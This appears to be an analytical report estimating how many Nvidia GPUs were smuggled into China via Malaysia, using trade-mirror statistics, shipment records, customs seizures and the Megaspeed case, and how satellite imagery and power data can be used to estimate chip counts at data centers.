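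AI servers probably account for most of the increase, since Malaysia's demand for laptops is unlikely to have suddenly grown fivefold. The figures don't show where the servers went next, though, and many could have stayed in Malaysia. TrendForce (2025) reported that Microsoft was about to open three data centers there, that Alibaba Cloud had opened its third, and that the local conglomerate YTL was developing a 275-acre site. It also reported that a new Supermicro plant in Johor, which began shipping in late 2024, could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. A plant like this imports parts and exports finished machines, so high imports don't show that Malaysia is keeping more computing power.

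The timing may also have an innocent explanation. A US rule due to take effect in May 2025 would have limited chip exports to Malaysia, so buyers had good reason to order early. The Commerce Department dropped the rule shortly before that date.

### The gap between Malaysia's and China's figures

Malaysia's onward trade with China is a better test because both countries record it. Mirror statistics compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports. In Juniewicz's comparison of the server trade in 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion in imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion in exports to China.

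The direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling. A seller in Malaysia who diverts servers has reason to keep them out of the export figures or disguise them. The buyer in China has less to hide, because importing a restricted Nvidia chip didn't break Chinese law for most of this period.

How many GPUs the $3.2 billion gap represents depends on the price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists alleged smuggling cases with the number of chips and the amount of money involved, which gives several possible prices:

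| Price per GPU | Basis | GPUs in $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Two alleged diversions of H100s, worth $140 million and $250 million | 128,000 |
| About $31,000 | The Supermicro case: $2.5 billion for about 80,000 GPUs, half of them B200s | 102,000 |
| $34,000 | SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate for a complete H100 server | 94,000 |
| $50,000 | A broker's resale of 2,400 GPUs for $120 million | 64,000 |

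Both cases in the first row come to exactly $25,000 per chip, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the dollar value. That price also leaves nothing for the rest of the server, which the customs value includes. The resale price is appropriate if Chinese importers declared what they actually paid. A count of 64,000 to 100,000 therefore seems more likely than one near 128,000, assuming that the whole gap consists of AI servers.

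If the 102,000 GPUs had the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, they would equal about 180,000 H100e. That is more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

### Innocent explanations for the gap

**Valuation** explains almost none of the gap. Countries normally record exports at their value when they leave and imports at a value that includes freight and insurance, as the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* page does for Malaysia's totals. Even a 10% addition for these costs, which would be high for goods this expensive, would only raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion. Freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to close the gap.

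**Origin** is harder to dismiss. China assigns an import to the country that made it, while Malaysia assigns an export to the last destination it knows about. The two can disagree even if everyone fills in the forms honestly. The table follows one $300,000 server along several invented routes:

| Route | Malaysia's figures | China's figures | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Johor, flown to Shanghai | Server to China | Server from Malaysia | Nothing |
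| Built in Johor, sold to a dealer in Hong Kong, resold to Shenzhen | Server to Hong Kong | Server from Malaysia | $300,000 |
| Built in Johor, declared as parts, flown to Shanghai | Parts to China | Server from Malaysia | $300,000 |
| Built in Taiwan, sent on to Shenzhen through a Malaysian free zone | Probably nothing | Server from Taiwan | Nothing |
| The same, but the importer declares Malaysia as the origin | Probably nothing | Server from Malaysia | $300,000 |

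Trade through Hong Kong could in principle explain all $3.2 billion. An analyst could test this, because Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by country of origin as well as by destination. If Hong Kong sent about $3 billion of Malaysian-made servers to China in those two years, the figures would roughly match. Even then, the trade might not have been lawful, since a restricted GPU needs a US license whichever way it reaches China.

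Transit trade explains the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures less well than it first appears to, because it adds to the gap only if someone declares the wrong origin. Countries generally leave goods in transit out of their export statistics, which would lower Malaysia's figure. But the Chinese figures should record a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia as Taiwanese.

This also means the gap misses some smuggling. If a smuggler sends a Taiwanese-built server through Kuala Lumpur and declares its true origin on the Chinese customs form, the server adds nothing to the gap. Actual diversion through Malaysia could therefore be larger or smaller than $3.2 billion.

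Classification could also explain much of the discrepancy, because one customs office may enter a GPU server as a computer and the other may enter it as parts. Adding codes 8473.30 and 8471.80 to both countries' totals would test this. If Malaysia's exports of parts to China exceed China's recorded imports of parts by about $3 billion, Malaysia recorded the missing servers as parts. Smugglers also misclassify goods on purpose, so finding the servers under another code wouldn't show whether the misclassification was deliberate.

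**Ordinary servers** can explain why China imports so much from Malaysia, but not why Malaysia doesn't record the exports. A company has no reason to hide lawful sales to China of web servers, or of servers with H20s, which Nvidia could sell there until April 2025. Ordinary servers can therefore explain the mismatch only in combination with one of the other explanations, for example if a dealer in Hong Kong bought them first. If the average value per machine in the Chinese data were near $300,000, most of the $3.8 billion would have to be AI servers, and if it were near $10,000, very little of it could be.

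Juniewicz describes the data as consistent with smuggling, which seems about right. The gap is too large for freight costs or routine errors to explain. The gap would be much stronger evidence of smuggling if trade through Hong Kong and exports of parts did not explain it either.

### What searches of shipment records have found

Shipment records give far smaller totals. For the three routes that Kondi mapped, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. An earlier search by All Eyes on Wagner found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060.

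| Evidence | Value | Share of the $3.2 billion gap |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS's 50 shipments | $13.4 million | 0.4% |
| Chinese procurement records, 56 chips | $1.7 million | 0.05% |
| All Eyes on Wagner's six shipments | $0.64 million | 0.02% |

The last column compares sizes and isn't a detection rate, because the searches cover different countries and years and some of the gap may not be smuggling. The Supermicro case allows a similar comparison without that problem. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million reached China in about three weeks, 38 times the value C4ADS found in three years.

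The searches find so little partly because they depend on how senders describe the goods. A search for "H100" can't find a server listed as "computer parts". C4ADS counted only chips that are explicitly named in the records, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The shipments it found averaged $268,000, about the price of one eight-GPU H100 server. Large smugglers have more to lose and probably word their descriptions more carefully.

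Individual records can still help connect specific companies, which national statistics cannot do. All Eyes on Wagner found that a Vietnamese company sent 8 A100s and then 16 more to a Hong Kong firm in 2024. That firm was reportedly the procurement arm of a listed electronics manufacturer in Suzhou.

The two Malaysian records that All Eyes on Wagner examined are harder to interpret. One describes the item as "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", but no such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming line. The description could be an attempt at disguise, though naming the H100 would undermine it. The other record is for an "A100 GPU baseboard", which All Eyes on Wagner takes to mean a single A100. A baseboard normally holds four or eight GPUs, so counting it as one chip could make the total several times too low.

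The sender in both Malaysian records was a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, so All Eyes on Wagner couldn't identify the supplier. It learned that the goods had flown to China on Malaysia Airlines, so these records included air freight.

In 2024, C4ADS combined import and export records for a *New York Times* investigation. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The same company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. The records suggest that the company sent the imported servers on to China, but they can't prove it without serial numbers.

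### Procurement records at the other end

Procurement notices from Chinese public institutions can still show who bought a chip when the shipping records end. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan, or about $30,000 each. The buyers were in at least six cities, from Beijing to Kunming.

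These records also take a lot of searching. Buyers often include the GPUs in a large order with many other products, and they often buy from regional resellers with no Nvidia license. For the 2024 investigation, C4ADS went through more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

Not every notice is evidence of a chip in China. The fact sheet's examples include a contract for four A100s at a state-owned telecommunications institute, awarded to a supplier that wasn't an authorized Nvidia distributor. They also include a tender, not yet awarded, from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but this shows only what the university wanted to buy. An A800 could also have entered China lawfully before October 2023, when the US government extended its controls to that model. Private companies, which probably buy most of the smuggled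 chips, don't have to publish contracts.

### When the model name appears in the data

Shipment records can reveal a large trade if the sender has no reason to hide it. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. That is 22 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments. The trade broke no Indian law, and the records included the server's model name.

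The price of $270,000 per server fits the description. It works out to $33,750 per GPU for a server with eight GPUs, almost the same as SemiAnalysis's estimate of $34,000 for an H100 server of that size. If every server held eight accelerators, the shipments contained 8,888 of them. The model name doesn't identify the accelerators, however, because Dell sells the XE9680 with Nvidia's H100 or AMD's MI300X, among others. An investigator would need the parts list for each Service Tag to know which chips went to Russia.

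*The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (November 2026), by the business-intelligence company WireScreen, reports more recent traces of this trade. It describes a reseller in Foshan, China, whose shipments of semiconductors and servers to Russian companies appear on the trade-data website 52WMB. The reseller also offered 80 servers with Nvidia B300 GPUs on a Russian-language Telegram channel. It said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Russia through Hong Kong. At eight GPUs per server, that would be 640 GPUs.

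The advertisement lists the chips and the route, and the trade data confirm that the reseller has shipped servers to Russia. Neither shows that these 80 servers existed or left Malaysia. Sellers on such channels sometimes advertise stock they don't have, and several sellers may advertise the same machines.

### Malaysia's permits and the airport seizures

Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule took effect immediately (The Decoder, *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*) and covers goods in transit (Free Malaysia Today, *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling*, 2025). Covering transit is important for an inventory because permits create a record of goods that Malaysia's trade statistics would probably leave out. But senders can try to avoid the rule by declaring the chips as something else, as two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026 show.

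On June 5 Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The declaration listed them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On October 15 officers found another 30 servers in the same zone, declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that customs linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. In each case the servers had flown in from one Asian country and were due to leave for another, but officials did not name either country.

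| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value in ringgit | 52.9 million | About 50 million |
| Value in US dollars, at the October exchange rate | $12.9 million | $12.2 million |
| Value per server | $179,000 | $407,000 |

The $16.7 million in the first headline is in Singapore dollars. Officials didn't name the chips, but the October figure would fit servers with eight Blackwells. The June figure is only about two-thirds of the price of an eight-GPU H100 server, so those machines may have held fewer or older GPUs, or customs may have used too low a value.

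Together the two shipments were worth about $25 million, nearly twice as much as the 50 shipments C4ADS found by searching three years of records from three countries. A search for Nvidia's model names would have missed both, because their descriptions didn't mention a GPU or even a server. Trade statistics based on the same declarations would probably have counted the servers as parts.

Weight is harder to disguise than contents, because an airline has to know it to load the plane safely. An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at the October value it is worth around $3,000 a kilogram. Customs could open a sample of heavy consignments declared as "components" and bound from Taiwan or Singapore for Hong Kong or China. This would produce many false alarms, because a lot of ordinary electronics takes the same route.

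Sharing declarations between countries could reduce false alarms. In November 2026 Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). If the three compared individual entries instead of totals, they could spot a consignment that left Singapore as servers and entered Malaysia as components. This would work only if the exporter declared the goods honestly at least once.

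A server maker's records could supply that accurate description. In early December, TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the Taiwanese company had shipped the server to Malaysia. Malaysian customs could use the date and first buyer in Gigabyte's records to search for that buyer's later exports, including any declared as components.

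## Comparing records with a physical count: the Megaspeed case

Gigabyte's server reached Malaysia and later turned up in Shanghai, so an accurate import record can still give the wrong current location. To find out how often this happens, someone has to count the machines on site. The largest public case of such a count involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia and Indonesia.

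Epoch AI quotes two counts of Megaspeed's hardware that Bloomberg published in December 2025. From its founding in 2023 through November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. On visits to Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

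### Where the import count comes from

The import figure is based on customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Thairath Online, and more than half of the GPUs were Blackwells. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) prints a record of this kind for servers that Aivres, a California company, flew from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024. The entry gives a value of $25.4 million, an HS code under 8471.80 and a description that names Nvidia's H800, but no quantity. At SemiAnalysis's price of $34,000 per GPU, the consignment held about 750 GPUs.

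The sender named the chip because it had nothing to hide. Nvidia considered Megaspeed a Singaporean company, which could lawfully buy chips that a Chinese company could not. The import count is therefore probably much more complete than a search for smuggled goods would be.

Even so, the record would be easy to misread. The importer is Speedmatrix, which an analyst would have to recognize as Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Reporters who went to its registered address found a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign, while the data centers they visited were in Johor. Epoch AI's ownership estimate also assigns all H800s to Chinese customers, so it would assign this consignment to the wrong owner.

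The choice of records matters even more. The New York Times found more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix from June 2024 to June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion, less than half of Bloomberg's total. Bloomberg covered a longer period and included Indonesia. At $34,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 59,000 GPUs. An investigator with only the Speedmatrix records would have found 27,000 more GPUs on site than Megaspeed seemed to have imported.

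Later reports don't provide a second count. C4ADS (2026) repeats the $4.6 billion figure and attributes it to press reports. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* gives a range of $4.6 to $4.8 billion.

### Checking the import count against prices

Dividing the value of the imports by the number of GPUs gives

$4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 = $33,800 per GPU.

That is almost exactly SemiAnalysis's price for a complete H100 server, but it looks a little low for a fleet that is more than half Blackwells. Estimates of the price of a Blackwell in a rack range from $36,000 to $49,000. If 55% of the GPUs were Blackwells at those prices and the rest cost $34,000 each, the same money would buy 109,000 to 131,000 GPUs. The gap would then be 23,000 to 45,000 GPUs.

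Given the price check, a counting error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Megaspeed had imported only 86,000 GPUs, they would have cost an average of $53,500 each, which is above these estimates even if all of them were Blackwells. The check would be circular if Bloomberg had calculated the number of GPUs from their value, but product descriptions like the one above would have let it identify many of the GPUs directly.

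A difference in definitions could also produce exactly this gap. If Megaspeed had 36,000 Hoppers and 50,000 Blackwells, counting packages would give 86,000 GPUs, and counting the two dies in each Blackwell would give 136,000. But if the Hoppers cost $34,000 each, the Blackwells would have cost $67,500 each, well above any of the estimates. Nvidia is also the one that sometimes counts dies, so this mistake would more likely inflate the site count than the import count.

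### What the site visits established

Nvidia did the site count itself. Because it had sold many of these chips, directly or through Aivres, it had an interest in finding them all and little reason to undercount, though it may not have seen every building. Its spokesman told The New York Times in October 2025 that staff had visited several times, most recently that week, and had found no evidence of diversion. He called Megaspeed "a small commercial cloud", which is odd given that it had 86,000 GPUs and even CoreWeave was running only 250,000 at the end of 2024.

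The phrase "equivalent to" in Bloomberg's account suggests that Nvidia counted machines and that someone converted that count into a number of GPUs, at perhaps eight per server and 72 per rack. This is a sensible way to count a large site quickly, but it would not detect GPUs that had been removed from their servers. Neither The New York Times' report nor the passage that Epoch AI quotes mentions a comparison of serial numbers.

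Without a comparison of serial numbers, 50,000 is only the difference between two totals. Some of the 86,000 GPUs could have come from a purchase that the customs data missed, in which case more than 50,000 of the imported ones would be unaccounted for. Comparing serial numbers would identify the missing machines, which investigators could then look for in repair files and resale listings.

US officials also made two visits:

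| Record | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia | Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Which buildings it went to and whether it stayed |
| BIS visit to a data center in Malaysia, September 2024 | Some Nvidia equipment was still in boxes | Whether anyone later moved the boxes |
| BIS check in Singapore, June 2025 | Officials met Megaspeed's chief executive | How many chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia |
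| Nvidia's site visits | Equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs was there | Whether these were the imported units, and what was elsewhere |

CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the June 2025 check took place at Megaspeed in Singapore. The servers were outside Singapore, so officials could have examined documents during the check but could hardly have counted GPUs.

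### Where the other 50,000 could be

The two counts may differ because they were made at different times. The import count ends in November 2025, but Epoch AI gives no date for the site count. If Megaspeed had imported 136,000 GPUs at an even pace from June 2024, the last 50,000 would have arrived after mid-May 2025. A site count from before then could explain the whole gap.

A count from that October could explain much less of the gap. The New York Times reported that, according to trade records, shipments of advanced Nvidia chips had stopped by late July. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg finding that imports continued after Nvidia cut the company off in June 2025. Both reports could be right if the chips imported after the cutoff arrived in June and July or went to Indonesia. At $34,000 to $49,000 each, $787 million would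 buy 16,000 to 23,000 GPUs, less than half of the gap.

**Transit and storage.** The boxes that officials saw in 2024 show that Megaspeed sometimes had equipment it had not installed. The 50,000 missing GPUs would fill 6,250 eight-GPU servers, or about 700 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and a few warehouses could hold them. But storing them would mean losing rental income. If 80% of them are Blackwells, as Epoch AI assumes, they could earn nearly $1 billion a year at the rental prices and 80% occupancy it uses for CoreWeave. A company would therefore want to install them quickly unless it lacked power or customers.

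**Affiliates.** Nvidia catalogued equipment that Megaspeed owned, so it may have left out machines belonging to related companies. In November 2026 the US government put seven companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists them, including Speedmatrix, a Thai Megaspeed company and several firms with unrelated names, such as Swiftdata and MSFusion. If Bloomberg's import count included affiliates that Nvidia's site count left out, that difference would explain some of the gap. Because one of the companies is Thai, servers could also have gone from Malaysia to Thailand, in which case they would be missing from the Malaysian sites without being in China.

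Double counting could explain part of the gap. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import data. Bloomberg may have removed such duplicates, but if it didn't, moving 10,000 GPUs between the two countries would account for a fifth of the gap.

US officials suspected in 2025 that some of the chips had gone on to China, but The New York Times' sources said they had no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI also does not treat the whole gap as smuggling. Its model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 diverted chips, although the upper figure would make Megaspeed one of the two largest cases in its database. Epoch AI notes that the missing chips seem to be mostly Blackwells. This could be because smugglers took the most valuable chips, or because the newest ones had not yet reached the sites when Nvidia counted.

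A Chinese company can use a GPU in Johor over the internet, so having Chinese customers isn't evidence of diversion. *MegaSpeed*, a short SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, names Alibaba as Megaspeed's main customer and reports a "massive buildout" of data centers in Malaysia. The reviewers couldn't get access to the service to test it. Their account supports the view that Megaspeed had a real business in Malaysia, which Nvidia's 86,000 GPUs already suggested.

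A combination of explanations seems more likely than any single one. If the import count were 10% too high and the site count 10% too low, the gap would shrink from 50,000 to about 28,000. Timing and affiliates could plausibly explain much of the rest, but a large smuggling operation could too.

### The investigations in November 2026

The most detailed official account is *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. According to the ministry, police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and police were trying to find out whether the servers then went somewhere other than the declared destination. They couldn't determine this from declarations made in Singapore,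 so they asked the United States and the destination countries for records.

The ministry complains that it received little help with Supermicro, an important source. Police and prosecutors raised this with US authorities in July 2025, and police have asked again several times since September. In February 2026 they concluded that there was too little evidence to establish that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations. The investigation of the company and six other people continues.

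Singapore's investigation, even if it succeeds, may not explain the gap Bloomberg reported. Most of the shipments that The New York Times found came from Aivres, and the one whose record it printed flew directly from the United States to Malaysia. Epoch AI lists Megaspeed's suppliers as Aivres and Nvidia, not Supermicro. Some of the servers that Singapore police are investigating may therefore not be the ones in Bloomberg's gap, and were perhaps bought by other companies under investigation.

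The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). EconoTimes reported that in May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed. If those records include serial numbers, the investigators already have the records they need to compare with a physical count.

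The Entity List decision is limited evidence that chips were diverted because, as Bot Mutiny points out, the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion and didn't state that any had occurred. The listing may also make the chips harder to follow. Nvidia now needs a license to send Megaspeed replacement parts, and the government will refuse one by default, so future warranty files will probably contain little information about these machines. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Singapore's prime minister said the day after the decision that his country would keep investigating. Malaysia is checking whether Speedmatrix sent its imports on.

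Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. It says no verifiable evidence supports the allegations (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). The company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). No result was public by early December.

The census could settle much of the question if the lawyers get a list of serial numbers from Nvidia and Aivres, access to every affiliate's sites and a single date for the count. Megaspeed is paying the lawyers, so an outside inspector should also test a random sample of the GPUs' identity keys. The alleged use of replica servers in the Supermicro case shows why checking labels wouldn't be enough. A census that reported only a total would have the same weakness as the 2025 count.

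### Culper Research's larger claim

Culper Research, a short seller, alleged in a May 2026 report that diversion was much larger, with China still driving more than 20% of Nvidia's Compute revenue in fiscal 2026 through both illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so Culper had a financial interest in making Nvidia look bad. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the claim in a letter to Nvidia that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The letter asks Nvidia for information and doesn't verify Culper's figure.

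Nvidia's public position is very different. The letter quotes Jensen Huang saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and in April 2026 that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero". He made both statements before Culper published its report, so neither was a response to its calculations. The first also looks too strong now that prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases, though the defendants may yet be acquitted.

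Nvidia's Compute revenue was $111 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, so 20% would be about $22 billion. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs would be worth $1.7 billion at the average import price. Even if all of them went to China, they would support only a small part of Culper's claim.

Culper's figure is for revenue "driven by China", which could include revenue from chips located elsewhere. A GPU that Alibaba rents in Johor could count toward it, but an inventory should place that GPU in Malaysia. China could therefore account for a large share of demand for Nvidia's chips while a much smaller share of them is on its territory.

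### What the gap implies for other customs counts

An import count can misstate the installed base if analysts misjudge how many chips arrived or if some chips later left. For Megaspeed, the price check suggests that the count of arrivals is roughly right, perhaps up to 25% too high. The number that left could be between zero and about 50,000. Better customs data would improve the count of arrivals but do little to show how many chips left, since smugglers misdescribe their exports.

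Journalists and officials examined Megaspeed because its purchases looked suspicious, so it is a poor guide to ordinary companies, and subtracting 37% from every importer's total would be a mistake. Suppose a country has imported 500,000 GPUs, including 136,000 for one company that has lost 50,000 of them, and every other importer still has all its chips. The country's shortfall is 50,000 GPUs, or 10%. Applying Megaspeed's rate to the whole country would give about 184,000.

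The error can also go the other way. A front company with convincing replicas on site would pass a simple count, and an importer with subsidiaries that analysts haven't identified could seem to have more chips than it bought. To measure the usual error, inspectors would have to choose importers at random, visit all of their sites at about the same time and compare serial numbers with the sellers' records. Inspectors would learn more about customs counts in general from even 20 such visits than from a perfect audit of Megaspeed.

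## Matching purchases to data centers

Nvidia could count Megaspeed's GPUs because its staff could enter the data centers. For most owners, an analyst has only an estimate of what the company bought and has to use outside evidence to find the data centers. Epoch AI does this for its data-center database with satellite images, permits, power records and company statements. Most of this evidence shows how much power a site can use, and an analyst can use that figure to estimate the number of chips.

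### Finding the building

News reports placed some Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Epoch AI also accidentally found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse. Analysts can usually identify one by the combination of large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Images taken over time show when the roof goes on and when the cooling units arrive.

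Permits add details that images can't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a US data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints and the facility owner's name. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. Utility documents can also help. For Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, Cleanview cites one from May 2025 that shows 150 MW of grid power and a request for another 150 MW.

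Outsiders can check the calculations more easily than the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much computing it can support. The calculation has two steps:

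**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip**

IT power is the electricity for servers and networking. Total facility power also includes cooling and lighting, and is typically 20–50% higher.

An image of a Google data center in Omaha shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

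Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

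The second step requires knowing which chips the data center contains. An H100 needs about 1,472 watts of IT power and a B200 about 2,080, so 100 MW can run about 68,000 H100s or 48,000 B200s. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the B200s would provide about 120,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 1.8 times as much computing power as the H100s.

Cooling units don't reveal which chip model a data center uses, so if the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI infers the model from its estimates of what the owner had bought about a quarter earlier. Its estimates of xAI's and Amazon's purchases rely partly on their data centers, so to avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the ownership estimates that don't depend on site data.

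### Stargate Abilene and CoreWeave

Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight data-center buildings in Texas. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In its ownership methodology, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026:

510,000 ÷ 590 = 864 H100e per MW.

Epoch AI used this ratio to check its estimate for CoreWeave, which had 850 MW at the end of 2025. Multiplying the ratio by 850 MW gives about 734,000 H100e, 6% below the 781,000 that Epoch AI had estimated from CoreWeave's filings.

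The agreement is partly luck, because the 590 MW seems to be total facility power. Epoch AI compared six estimates of Abilene's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW, or 588 MW for four buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) also lists the site at 0.6 GW of total facility power. The newer site record, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, lists the same four buildings at 509,000 H100e but only 412 MW of IT power, or about 1,235 H100e per MW.

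Epoch AI treats CoreWeave's 850 MW as IT power, so the ratio to use is 1,235 H100e per MW. This gives 1.05 million H100e, 34% more than the estimate from filings, mainly because the ratio comes from Abilene, which has only Blackwells, while about half of CoreWeave's GPUs were Hoppers from before 2025. Applying the ratio only to the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025, and adding its 250,000 older GPUs, gives 855,000, which is 9% above the estimate from filings. Some of the GPUs added in 2025 were also Hoppers, which would explain most of the remaining difference.

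Crusoe's disclosures about Abilene provide a useful check on the estimate of Blackwell's power use. Crusoe reported 50,000 GPUs and 103 MW of IT power per building, or 2,060 watts per GPU, which is within 1% of the figure Epoch AI derived from server specifications. But both CoreWeave estimates assume that servers fill the same 850 MW. If a tenth of that capacity had been empty, both estimates would be too high but would still agree.

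The ratio also varies widely between sites, as Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates show:

| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | B200, B300 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 | B200, B300 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,184 |
| Colossus 1 | H100, H200, B200 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 812 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 789 |
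| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B, 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |

Using Abilene's ratio for Horinger would overestimate its computing power 2.6-fold.

The March estimate for Abilene was also too early. An image from March 24 shows that buildings 3 and 4 were apparently finished but had fewer cars outside than the first two. In late April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 255,000 H100e in March and reached 509,000 in late May. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI assumes that the last two were running by November 1, based on how long the earlier ones took.

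Abilene is also a rare case in which a reported purchase matches a building plan. Epoch AI cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that Oracle would buy 400,000 Blackwells for the site, which is exactly 50,000 for each of the eight buildings. The reported cost was $40 billion, but that many GPUs in racks should cost about $20 billion. The reported cost may have included other equipment or a planned expansion.

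### xAI's holdings

xAI, now part of SpaceX, keeps nearly all its own chips at two sites in the Memphis area, so Epoch AI estimates its holdings by adding the two together.

The count for Colossus 1 comes mainly from company statements. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s at the site, together equivalent to 276,000 H100s. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, gave a similar total of over 220,000 GPUs. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) also lists about 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, but its figures may come from the same company statements.

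Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* relies on SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, which describes the data center's first cluster as about 110,000 "GB200 processors" using 210 MW. This could mean 110,000 B200s or 110,000 superchips with two B200s each. The power use shows that it means B200s, because 210 MW is about 1,900 watts per processor, roughly right for one B200 and its share of the server. Satellite images from September 2025 show 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW.

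The first cluster comes to 278,000 H100e, which brings xAI's total at the end of 2025 to about 550,000. The total excludes a smaller site in Atlanta with a reported 12,000 GPUs and includes all of Colossus 2, although outside investors own part of it.

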